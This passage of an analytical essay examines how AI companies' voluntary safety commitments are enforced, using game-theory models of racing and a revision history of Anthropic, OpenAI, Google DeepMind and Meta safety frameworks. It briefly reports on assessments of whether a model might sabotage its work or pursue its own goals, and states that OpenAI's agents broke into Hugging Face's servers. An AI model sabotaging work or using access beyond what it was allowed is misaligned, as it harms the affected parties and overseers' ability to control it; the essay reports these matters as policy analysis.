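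Gallagher also argues that SB 53's fines are too small to deter companies. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or $1 million every 26 minutes. But if a $1 million fine is too small to stop a company from breaking a promise, it is probably also too small to stop it from making one. Larger fines could discourage companies from making promises. If a promise brings in $10 million of extra business and carries a 5% risk of an accidental violation, a $1 million fine adds an expected cost of only $50,000, so the promise is still worth making. A $600 million fine would raise the expected cost to $30 million, and the company would do better not to make the promise.

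Dropping some promises might not be so bad. GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. A customer may learn more from three promises that a company expects to keep than from ten that it doesn't. Still, employees who object to a release can point to a promise, even one the company might break.

Governments could also set minimum standards, so that a company could not escape its duties by promising less. Gallagher compares this with American accounting, in which an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Without minimum standards, an auditor might correctly report that a company had followed its framework, even if the framework required almost nothing.

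The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI is changing too fast for lawmakers to write the best standards, and the AEI report also favours starting with transparency. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a compromise in which the government would set the outcomes it wanted and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them.

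A promise that a company moves into a voluntary document is still subject to consumer protection law, which covers misleading public claims wherever the company makes them. California's complaint relies heavily on OpenAI's public assurances. The law gives companies a reason to make accurate promises, but it doesn't encourage them to make ambitious ones. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it may not have misled anyone.

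### What reaches a small startup

The new AI laws mostly don't cover small startups. SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its framework requirements apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A ten-person company that sells hiring software falls far below both thresholds. Its employees have some protection under California's older whistleblower law, but it is hard for them to report anonymously because the founder can guess who made the report.

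The FTC can pursue companies of any size. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, of claiming without evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The FTC also alleged that the company had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, after claiming to have used millions of faces. IntelliVision agreed to an order that barred it from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or bias. A startup that publishes claims about fairness therefore takes on some legal risk, especially if the claims are factual and can be tested.

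Customers can go further by writing a startup's promises into their contracts. An employer that buys hiring software could insist on a yearly bias audit and the right to stop paying if the software fails it. This may be the most practical way to enforce a startup's promises, but it requires a customer who cares about them and has enough bargaining power.

New York City has tried to create demand for audits by law. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission and publish independent bias audits of them. "Null Compliance" (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The study could not determine how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law let employers decide whether their software played a large enough part in hiring to be covered.

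## Formal models of competition: when a company would keep a costly promise

A fine can make breaking a promise expensive for a company, but keeping the promise can also be expensive if a rival doesn't do the same. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Simple games can show how large a penalty would have to be, and how quickly someone would have to notice a breach, for a company that cared only about profit to keep its word.

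### Two companies and one safeguard

Suppose two companies have each promised to test every model for an extra month before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3. If only one breaks it, that company reaches customers sooner and earns 4, while the other earns 0. If both break it, neither reaches customers first, their products are worse, and each earns 1.

| Company's earnings | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
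|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the safeguard | 3 | 0 |
| Company drops it | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company earns 1 more by dropping the safeguard. The rival faces the same choice, so both drop it and earn 1 each, although each would earn 3 if both kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The promise makes no difference, because there is no penalty for breaking it.

Suppose the model also includes a penalty p for dropping the safeguard, and q is the chance that someone detects it. The expected penalty is then q times p. Since a company gains 1 by dropping the safeguard, keeping it is the better choice when q times p exceeds 1. With a penalty of 5, the chance of detection must exceed 20%. With a penalty of 2, it must exceed 50%, and a penalty below 1 is too small even if detection is certain.

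The penalty for breaking a promise could be a fine, a lost contract or the departure of valued staff. It is harder to detect when a company breaks a promise to guard model weights than when it breaks a promise to run a bug bounty, so the penalty for the first must be larger.

### When rivals can retaliate

AI companies release models repeatedly, so they can respond to what a rival did last time. Suppose each company keeps the safeguard until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. How well this protects the safeguard depends on the discount factor, δ, the value today of earning 1 in the next round. A patient company might have a δ of 0.9.

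A company that always keeps the safeguard earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). One that drops it earns 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the safeguard earns at least as much if δ is 1/3 or more, so even a fairly impatient company would keep its promise.

If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the company earns 4 in each of those rounds before its earnings fall to 1. The condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3, so δ must be at least 0.58 for a delay of two rounds and 0.87 for a delay of eight.

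The discount factor also depends on how long the companies expect to compete. If there is a 50% chance each round that someone will win the market for good, δ cannot be above 0.5. That is high enough if rivals notice a lapse after one round, but not if they take two. If both companies know which round will be the last, both will drop the safeguard in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. That removes the reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

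In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar limit on delay in a more realistic model. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If either firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good.

When this danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace even if each sees the other's progress late. In between, racing and a safe pace can both be stable, but the safe pace lasts only if the delay in seeing a rival's progress is short enough. Otherwise a firm can speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot erase by racing later. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay.

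Faster detection can also backfire, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, each firm suspects that the other may never stop, whatever the danger. When detection is fast, a firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. At intermediate levels of trust, this can keep both firms from stopping early, until detection becomes fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile.

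### What competitor clauses can do

In the repeated game, each company keeps the safeguard only while its rival does, which works like a competitor clause. If one company sincerely promised to keep the safeguard whatever its rival did, the rival could drop its own and earn 4 in every round. An unconditional promise may therefore restrain the industry less than a conditional one, even if it looks stronger.

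A competitor clause deters a rival only if the rival has something to lose from retaliation. If the rival has already dropped the safeguard for good, the clause just frees the company from its own promise.

False alarms are also dangerous. Suppose both companies are keeping the safeguard, but each has a 5% chance per round of wrongly concluding that the other has dropped it. The chance that both are still keeping it after ten rounds is only 36%. A company can reduce this risk by demanding good evidence before it retaliates, but gathering it takes time, and delay makes cheating more profitable.

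### When information about rivals makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The race happens only once, so nobody can retaliate. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

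A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out how much safety each team would choose, given what the others choose. With μ set to 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

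| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut safety to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety just enough to stay out of the runner-up's reach, so a close race is especially dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race was always safest when no team knew any team's capability, including its own. But when enmity was low and skill mattered little, it could be safer for all teams to know every team's capability than for each to know only its own.

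People behaved somewhat like this in the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also considered their opponent's previous move, as companies do in the repeated game.

The danger of information in Armstrong and colleagues' model is compatible with the case for monitoring, because the two concern different facts. Teams in that model learn who is ahead, while companies in the repeated game learn who has dropped a safeguard and can respond. A company could therefore publish audits of its safeguards while saying little about how capable its next AI model is. This would not work for a promise to go slowly, because a rival's capabilities are the best evidence of whether it has kept that promise, which is why openness about capabilities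 helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

### Promises backed by sanctions

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) allows developers to make promises. Two developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe development costs money and proceeds at a speed of 1. Unsafe development is faster and costs nothing extra, but a developer that wins this way may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains.

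Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the chance of disaster is below 33%, the developers do better on average when everyone takes the risk. If it is above 78%, they choose safety without outside pressure. Between those figures, they would all do better if everyone chose safety, but they tend to choose unsafe development.

Before the race, the two developers can agree to be safe, but the agreement takes effect only if both join. If one breaks it, the other developer or an outside institution can slow the offender down. Developers that refuse to join can take risks without punishment. Han and colleagues calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever earns the most.

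In the lower part of the middle range, one strategy came to dominate. Developers using it joined agreements, kept their promises, punished partners that broke theirs, and developed unsafely against anyone who refused to join. This last element, a competitor clause, removed the advantage of refusing. When the chance of disaster was low, most developers stayed out of agreements and took risks openly. Punishing all unsafe development would have discouraged this risk-taking, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation.

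Much of the effect came from sanctions. When punishing an offender slowed the punisher just as much, some developers joined and then cheated. Weaker institutional sanctions also had less effect in the middle range. In the main example, the sanction was very harsh, cutting an offender's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and every breach was detected. Few AI companies could do this to a rival, although a regulator's fines and investigations might have a similar effect.

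The model also leaves out harm to the public, treating a disaster as a loss only for the developer that took the risk. Taking a 30% chance of disaster is much harder to defend if other people would be hurt too.

### What one company's restraint achieves

Promises without penalties do worse in more recent work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Gan chose the numbers so that racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Under a common rule that served the labs' joint interests, the same progress would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

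Gan measures risk as cumulative hazard, a running total that determines the chance of catastrophe. Labs under a common rule would accept another month of delay if it lowered this total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would require at least 8.3 points: 0.25 because it wants its payoff sooner, 0.5 because it ignores the risk it imposes on the other labs, and 7.5 because it is competing for the prize. A lab that had promised to go at the common pace would therefore gain by speeding up again, and Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold.

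The White House accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, and Gan argues that it will not slow the race. Even if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%, partly because the labs would race faster.

This pessimism depends partly on the assumption that Gan's labs choose one pace and stick to it. They therefore cannot retaliate when a rival speeds up, and retaliation is what protects the promise in the repeated game. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that ways of binding companies to their commitments can improve welfare in some environments but not all.

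### Does safety pay?

All these results depend on whether a company profits from dropping a safeguard. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined when it would profit in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They pointed out that customers may pay more for safe products, courts can make companies pay for harm, and regulators can punish carelessness. Many employees also care about how their work affects other people.

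Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought this was because customers, courts and regulators make drug companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product, and a catastrophe could cost more than any company could pay. But Askell and colleagues accepted that being first may not be worth much in AI, which would give companies less reason to cut corners.

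Changing one or two numbers in the original game shows what is at stake in this dispute:

| Structure | Both keep | Company drops alone | Company keeps alone | Both drop | Company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Drop the safeguard |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Do what the rival does |
| Safety pays | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Keep the safeguard |

The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. With these numbers, a company should keep the safeguard if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. In the last row, a race to the top, a careful company attracts enough customers or staff that its rivals have to copy it.

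The risk of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If dropping the safeguard brings more than a 25% chance of losing everything, the expected reward for dropping it alone falls from 4 to below 3. Executives who disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about which game they are in. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk.

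The effect of a promise also differs across the three structures. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company will break its promise unless it faces penalties or retaliation. If keeping the safeguard is profitable in itself, the company would have kept it without a promise. A promise can make the most difference in a stag hunt, where it can persuade a rival that it is safe to cooperate. Even there, the rival may have little reason to believe it, because a company that plans to drop the safeguard also earns more if its rival keeps it, so it would have reason to promise the same thing.

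An executive's support for a joint pause does not show whether AI companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because companies prefer joint restraint to a race in both. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". His answer fits both games, which differ in whether a company would still hold back once its rivals had stopped and it could get ahead by continuing.

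Startups and the companies whose models they use may also differ in whether they would keep a costly promise. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one language model provider and several firms that build products on its model. Competition generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider might invest too little because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. A startup that sells hiring software could therefore gain from being careful even if its supplier would not.

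### An observation that would tell them apart

Researchers could learn most from a case in which one company had to adopt a costly safeguard and its rivals did not have to. Companies usually choose when to adopt safeguards, and may wait until they are cheap, so voluntary adoption is poor evidence of how safeguards affect a company's ability to compete. Suppose a court ordered one of several similar companies to spend an extra month testing each model. If the company lost customers and staff to faster rivals and ended the extra testing as soon as the order expired, that would count against the view that safety helps a company compete. If it gained customers and kept the extra testing, and its rivals adopted it too, that would be good evidence of a race to the top.

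An order requiring every company to test its models could help show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. After the order expired, companies in a stag hunt would keep testing as long as they expected the others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, at least one would soon stop unless it feared retaliation.

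## Revision histories: how safety frameworks changed as they came closer to applying

A company that expects a promise to become burdensome can rewrite it instead of breaking it. Readers can look for this by comparing successive versions of the company's safety framework, dating each change, and checking whether it came before or after the old wording would have applied.

A company learns most about a threshold when its models get close to it, so even an honest company will correct many of its rules shortly before they apply. A late change therefore does not prove bad faith. The direction of the changes is better evidence of motive, because a company that was only learning should sometimes find its rules too lax and tighten them.

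The method cannot detect when a company reinterprets a rule without editing it. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of doing this with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's history is the easiest to follow because the company publishes old versions of its policy and a log of changes. The first version, from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Its central promise was that Anthropic would stop scaling up its models, or hold back new ones, if its ability to build them outpaced its ability to protect them (Mowshowitz, 2026).

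Even this version, according to GovAI, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic made this exception much broader. It could now lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to act.

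In version 2, Anthropic also softened its commitment on late safeguards. It promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready, which allowed temporary measures instead of a pause.

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and better protection of model weights. It had changed two related commitments that spring. On 31 March, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. That promise would have required it to define the ASL-4 tests within two months. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not appear in neat groups, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

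On 14 May, eight days before the safeguards took effect, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and the revision extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it.

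Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that some people at Anthropic had believed ASL-3 was meant to stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights. He thinks this would have been unrealistic in the time available. The company may therefore have been right that the stricter standard was unnecessary, but it adopted the narrower one just when it would have struggled to meet the stricter one.

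The table lists all eight revisions up to version 3.4, which was still in force on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic.

| Version | Main changes | Easier to satisfy? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Broader escape clause; six months between rounds of testing instead of three; new threshold for AI research | Mostly easier |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance; new weapons threshold | Mixed |
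| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Easier |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No pause commitment; new reports and public goals | Easier on safeguards, harder on disclosure |
| 3.1, early April 2026 | Research threshold depends on AI progress, not on researchers' productivity | Easier |
| 3.2, late April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve reviewers | Harder |
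| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; fewer staff must receive full risk reports; company must disclose redactions | Mostly easier |

Version 3.3 is hard to classify because Anthropic moved two parts of the threshold in opposite directions. It lowered the damage a weapon must be able to do, from far more than COVID-19 did to about as much. But it raised the capability a model must have, from giving "significant" help to replacing a kind of specialist of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

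Since version 2.2, Anthropic has mostly tightened its rules on what it discloses and who reviews it, while mostly loosening those on which safeguards it must have and what triggers them.

### What changed in version 3.0

Besides the pause commitment, the February 2026 rewrite removed Anthropic's plan to reach RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop governments from stealing its model weights. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made that standard a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic would promote but "cannot commit to following" alone.

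Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher would have required an "affirmative case", a written argument that identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had dealt with them. On 10 February, two weeks before the threshold was removed, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that it was getting harder to be confident and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

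Anthropic had not avoided the work, despite how this looks. On the day it reported its doubts, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report included some of what an affirmative case would have covered. But Anthropic lost a rule that would have required an affirmative case for future models.

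GovAI noted that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from its policy, along with a mention of cyber operations as an ability under assessment. Anthropic gave no reason, but GovAI guessed that the company no longer thought these risks were likely to cause a catastrophe. Seven months later, OpenAI rated one of its own models as critical for the first time, in cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals did. It added regular risk reports, which must give its view of the total risk and its reasons for going ahead. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promised to "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it could not reach them. It promised to match its competitors' safeguards in some circumstances.

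The new competitor clauses reversed Anthropic's default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, because uncertainty now leaves the weaker safeguards in place rather than the strong ones. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

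### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main defence was that a pause by one company would not help if less careful rivals continued. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also said the thresholds had been less useful than it hoped. It had expected a model crossing one to persuade other companies and governments to act. But once its models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer show that the risk was low, and slower studies did not show that it was high. By the time a laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity" and said its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to act.

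Karnofsky's more original argument is that the old policy pressured the company to find its models safe. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next major thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from government-backed thieves by then, except by pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He thought a rule with a softer penalty might produce more honest assessments.

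He also argues that a rigid rule can waste effort. Anthropic's security staff concentrated on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, and he worries that this led them to neglect more ordinary security. But he credits the old policy with some achievements, including filters against weapons-related requests. He thinks Anthropic would have made these filters less robust without the policy, which gave the many teams that had to cooperate on them a shared goal.

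This last example also supports the critics. Karnofsky may be right that embarrassment at missing a public, nonbinding standard is enough to push a company, but the filters were a success of the old policy, under which Anthropic had said it would hold models back if the safeguards were not ready.

Karnofsky says he had pushed for the rewrite for about a year because of flaws in the policy's design. He denies that it was a response to high risk from current models or to a recent loss of hope in regulation. But the flaw he describes in most detail is that the policy would probably have required a long pause, which many readers had thought was its purpose.

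### A promise that sounded firmer than it was

The most damaging charge against Anthropic is that it let people believe its safety policy was binding. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which a critic complained that the first version of the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

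In Anthropic's defence, the policy always allowed amendments, and its text included the escape clause. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had firmly committed to pausing, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

The impression benefited the company. Mowshowitz argues that people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic, and Habryka says that they made it more acceptable to work there. If so, Anthropic received much of the benefit of the promise in its first two years and withdrew it before it had to bear most of the burden of keeping it. This would be a problem even if the original promise was foolish. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it,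 but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, which he considers more honest than quietly breaking the commitment later. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so significantly hurt its own interests.

GovAI's researchers disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They thought the company had three options: keep its promise to pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the third because the second would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, so they thought less was lost when it dropped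 the promise.

But the three options leave out smaller promises that Anthropic could have made without depending on rivals. GovAI suggests some, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals or a rule that the board must approve the release of models above a certain level. Neither would have required a long pause, so the collective-action argument, which explains why Anthropic did not promise to stop alone, does not explain why it promised so little else.

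### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and did not claim that a current model had reached the threshold. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model had probably not reached it.

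The old policy had a very similar threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and people at Anthropic generally understood that reaching it would require protection against theft by governments. Had that policy still applied in 2026, Anthropic might have had to choose between pausing and using its escape clause. This is not certain, because the old threshold depended on what a model could do, while the new one also depends on what the company expects.

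Under version 3.4, Anthropic does not have to stop just because the threshold is met. The company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish its findings subject to outside review. It must delay only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have the risk under control.

This episode is a rough test of Karnofsky's argument about incentives. Once the penalty was lower, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on forecasts and without waiting for proof, as he would have predicted. But a company that sells shares also has legal reasons to warn investors about serious risks, so the prospectus may have prompted the disclosure. GovAI had feared that an admission of danger would attract less attention than a pause, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's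 newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic had also changed the definition of the threshold twice since February. Version 3.0 could have been read to cover a doubling of researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic ruled out that reading. This made the threshold harder to reach, because doubling the work that goes into research usually less than doubles the progress. On 8 July Anthropic also ruled out cases in which AI tools only offset a slowdown with other causes.

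The cut-off date for Anthropic's second risk report fell one week after the July change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low at that date but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold. The public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold, but the figure was so close to 2 that small changes in the definition could decide the answer.

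The reports and reviews were supposed to make up for the weaker promises, and so far they have been useful but limited. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the first report's section on automated research did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. Anthropic had invited this review, which suggests that it wanted more than praise. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

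In February Anthropic gave up a rule that outsiders could have used to say when it had to stop, but it has not ruled out stopping. In April it clarified that it could pause even when its policy did not require a pause. In November Amodei described halting AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down, and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

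### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The new version no longer tracked persuasion, the danger that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale, which OpenAI said it would handle through its usage rules instead. The new version also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly disclose the adjustment, and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival.

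These conditions make the clause stricter than it first appears, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The requirement to announce the change is the most useful, because outsiders would at least know that the company had used the clause.

In February 2025, OpenAI warned that its models were close to giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, so it knew that the "high" threshold was near. Its 2025 revision still kept a threshold of this kind, and in July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as the first to reach it and applied the corresponding safeguards. The timing of the revision therefore does not suggest that OpenAI was trying to escape its rule on biological weapons.

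OpenAI's more recent changes made its rules stricter. "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases, and OpenAI published a new framework the same month. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, and it had rated Astra as critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore tightened its rules after they had been tested and a serious failure had become public. California sued OpenAI two days before the new framework came out. Work on the framework must have begun before the lawsuit, but by the time it was published, OpenAI had many reasons to look strict. Rules adopted under pressure can still be good, but their value will depend on whether OpenAI keeps them when the pressure fades.

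In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause development or deployment, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In the second version, from February 2025, it presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. Anthropic took a similar step a year later. That September, however, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and extended some of its safety reviews to models used only inside the company.

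The two companies reacted in opposite ways to similar dangers, so it is hard to argue that either based its decision on the science alone. They may have disagreed about how dangerous manipulation was, or about whether a safety framework was the right place to deal with it.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, could weaken in a way that its revision history would not show. It required Meta to stop only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the requirement could cover fewer models each time a rival released a dangerous one. Meta has since updated the framework.

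Reviewers for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index accused the industry of moving the goalposts and found that four leading developers had weakened their promises to pause. GovAI had worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding the same transparency. The dates only partly support the idea that the others followed Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic's policy had allowed it to lower its safeguards in response to rivals since October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some of their own promises depend on rivals in early 2025, well before the rewrite. OpenAI also made its requirements stricter in the autumn, so the other companies did not all keep weakening their commitments.

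### Telling learning from erosion

The easiest thing to check is whether a company's change log is complete. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most revisions, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report. It also archives roadmap goals that it has completed or significantly changed, with their original wording and target dates. OpenAI's list of changes in April 2025 was less complete. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that it didn't mention that the company had removed a requirement to test versions of models that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training for a particular purpose.

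The reason a company gives should also fit the change it makes. Uncertainty about which tests work is a good reason to stop naming tests in advance, as Anthropic did in 2024, but it would not justify lowering a security standard. A change the company doesn't explain, such as Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from its policy, deserves more suspicion than one whose reason readers can dispute.

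If a company was still complying with the old text on the day it made the change, the revision probably was not an attempt to escape the commitment. Anthropic's extension of its testing interval from three months to six fails this check, because the company had just missed the old deadline. Its decision to drop its pause commitment is harder to judge, because it was not yet in breach but its leaders thought it might be within two years.

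Companies should also be able to point to changes that made their own requirements stricter. These count for more if they affect the same kind of duty as the ones that were relaxed. More disclosure is valuable, but it does not replace a safeguard, because documenting a model well does not prevent its theft.

Mowshowitz expects companies to keep adjusting thresholds that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he writes that he would like them to honour a threshold even when they think it should not count. Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change every policy. A company could partly satisfy both by applying each revision only to models it has not yet started to train. This would let it correct a bad rule for future models while preventing it from rewriting the rule for a model that was about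 to fail it.

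## Episodes in which a commitment became costly

A company can revise most of its commitments before they require any sacrifice. Occasionally a commitment requires one before the company has revised it, and outsiders can watch what the company does. Even then, the company may have had other reasons to keep its promise, or may have sincerely changed its mind if it dropped it.

### Two bans on military work

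Google's 2018 principles listed things the company would not build, such as weapons and any surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google wrote the list under pressure from its staff, thousands of whom had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI helped to analyse drone footage. Google had already told employees it would let the contract expire.

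That October, Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also said it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Amazon was the favourite to win, so Google may have given up a bid it expected to lose.

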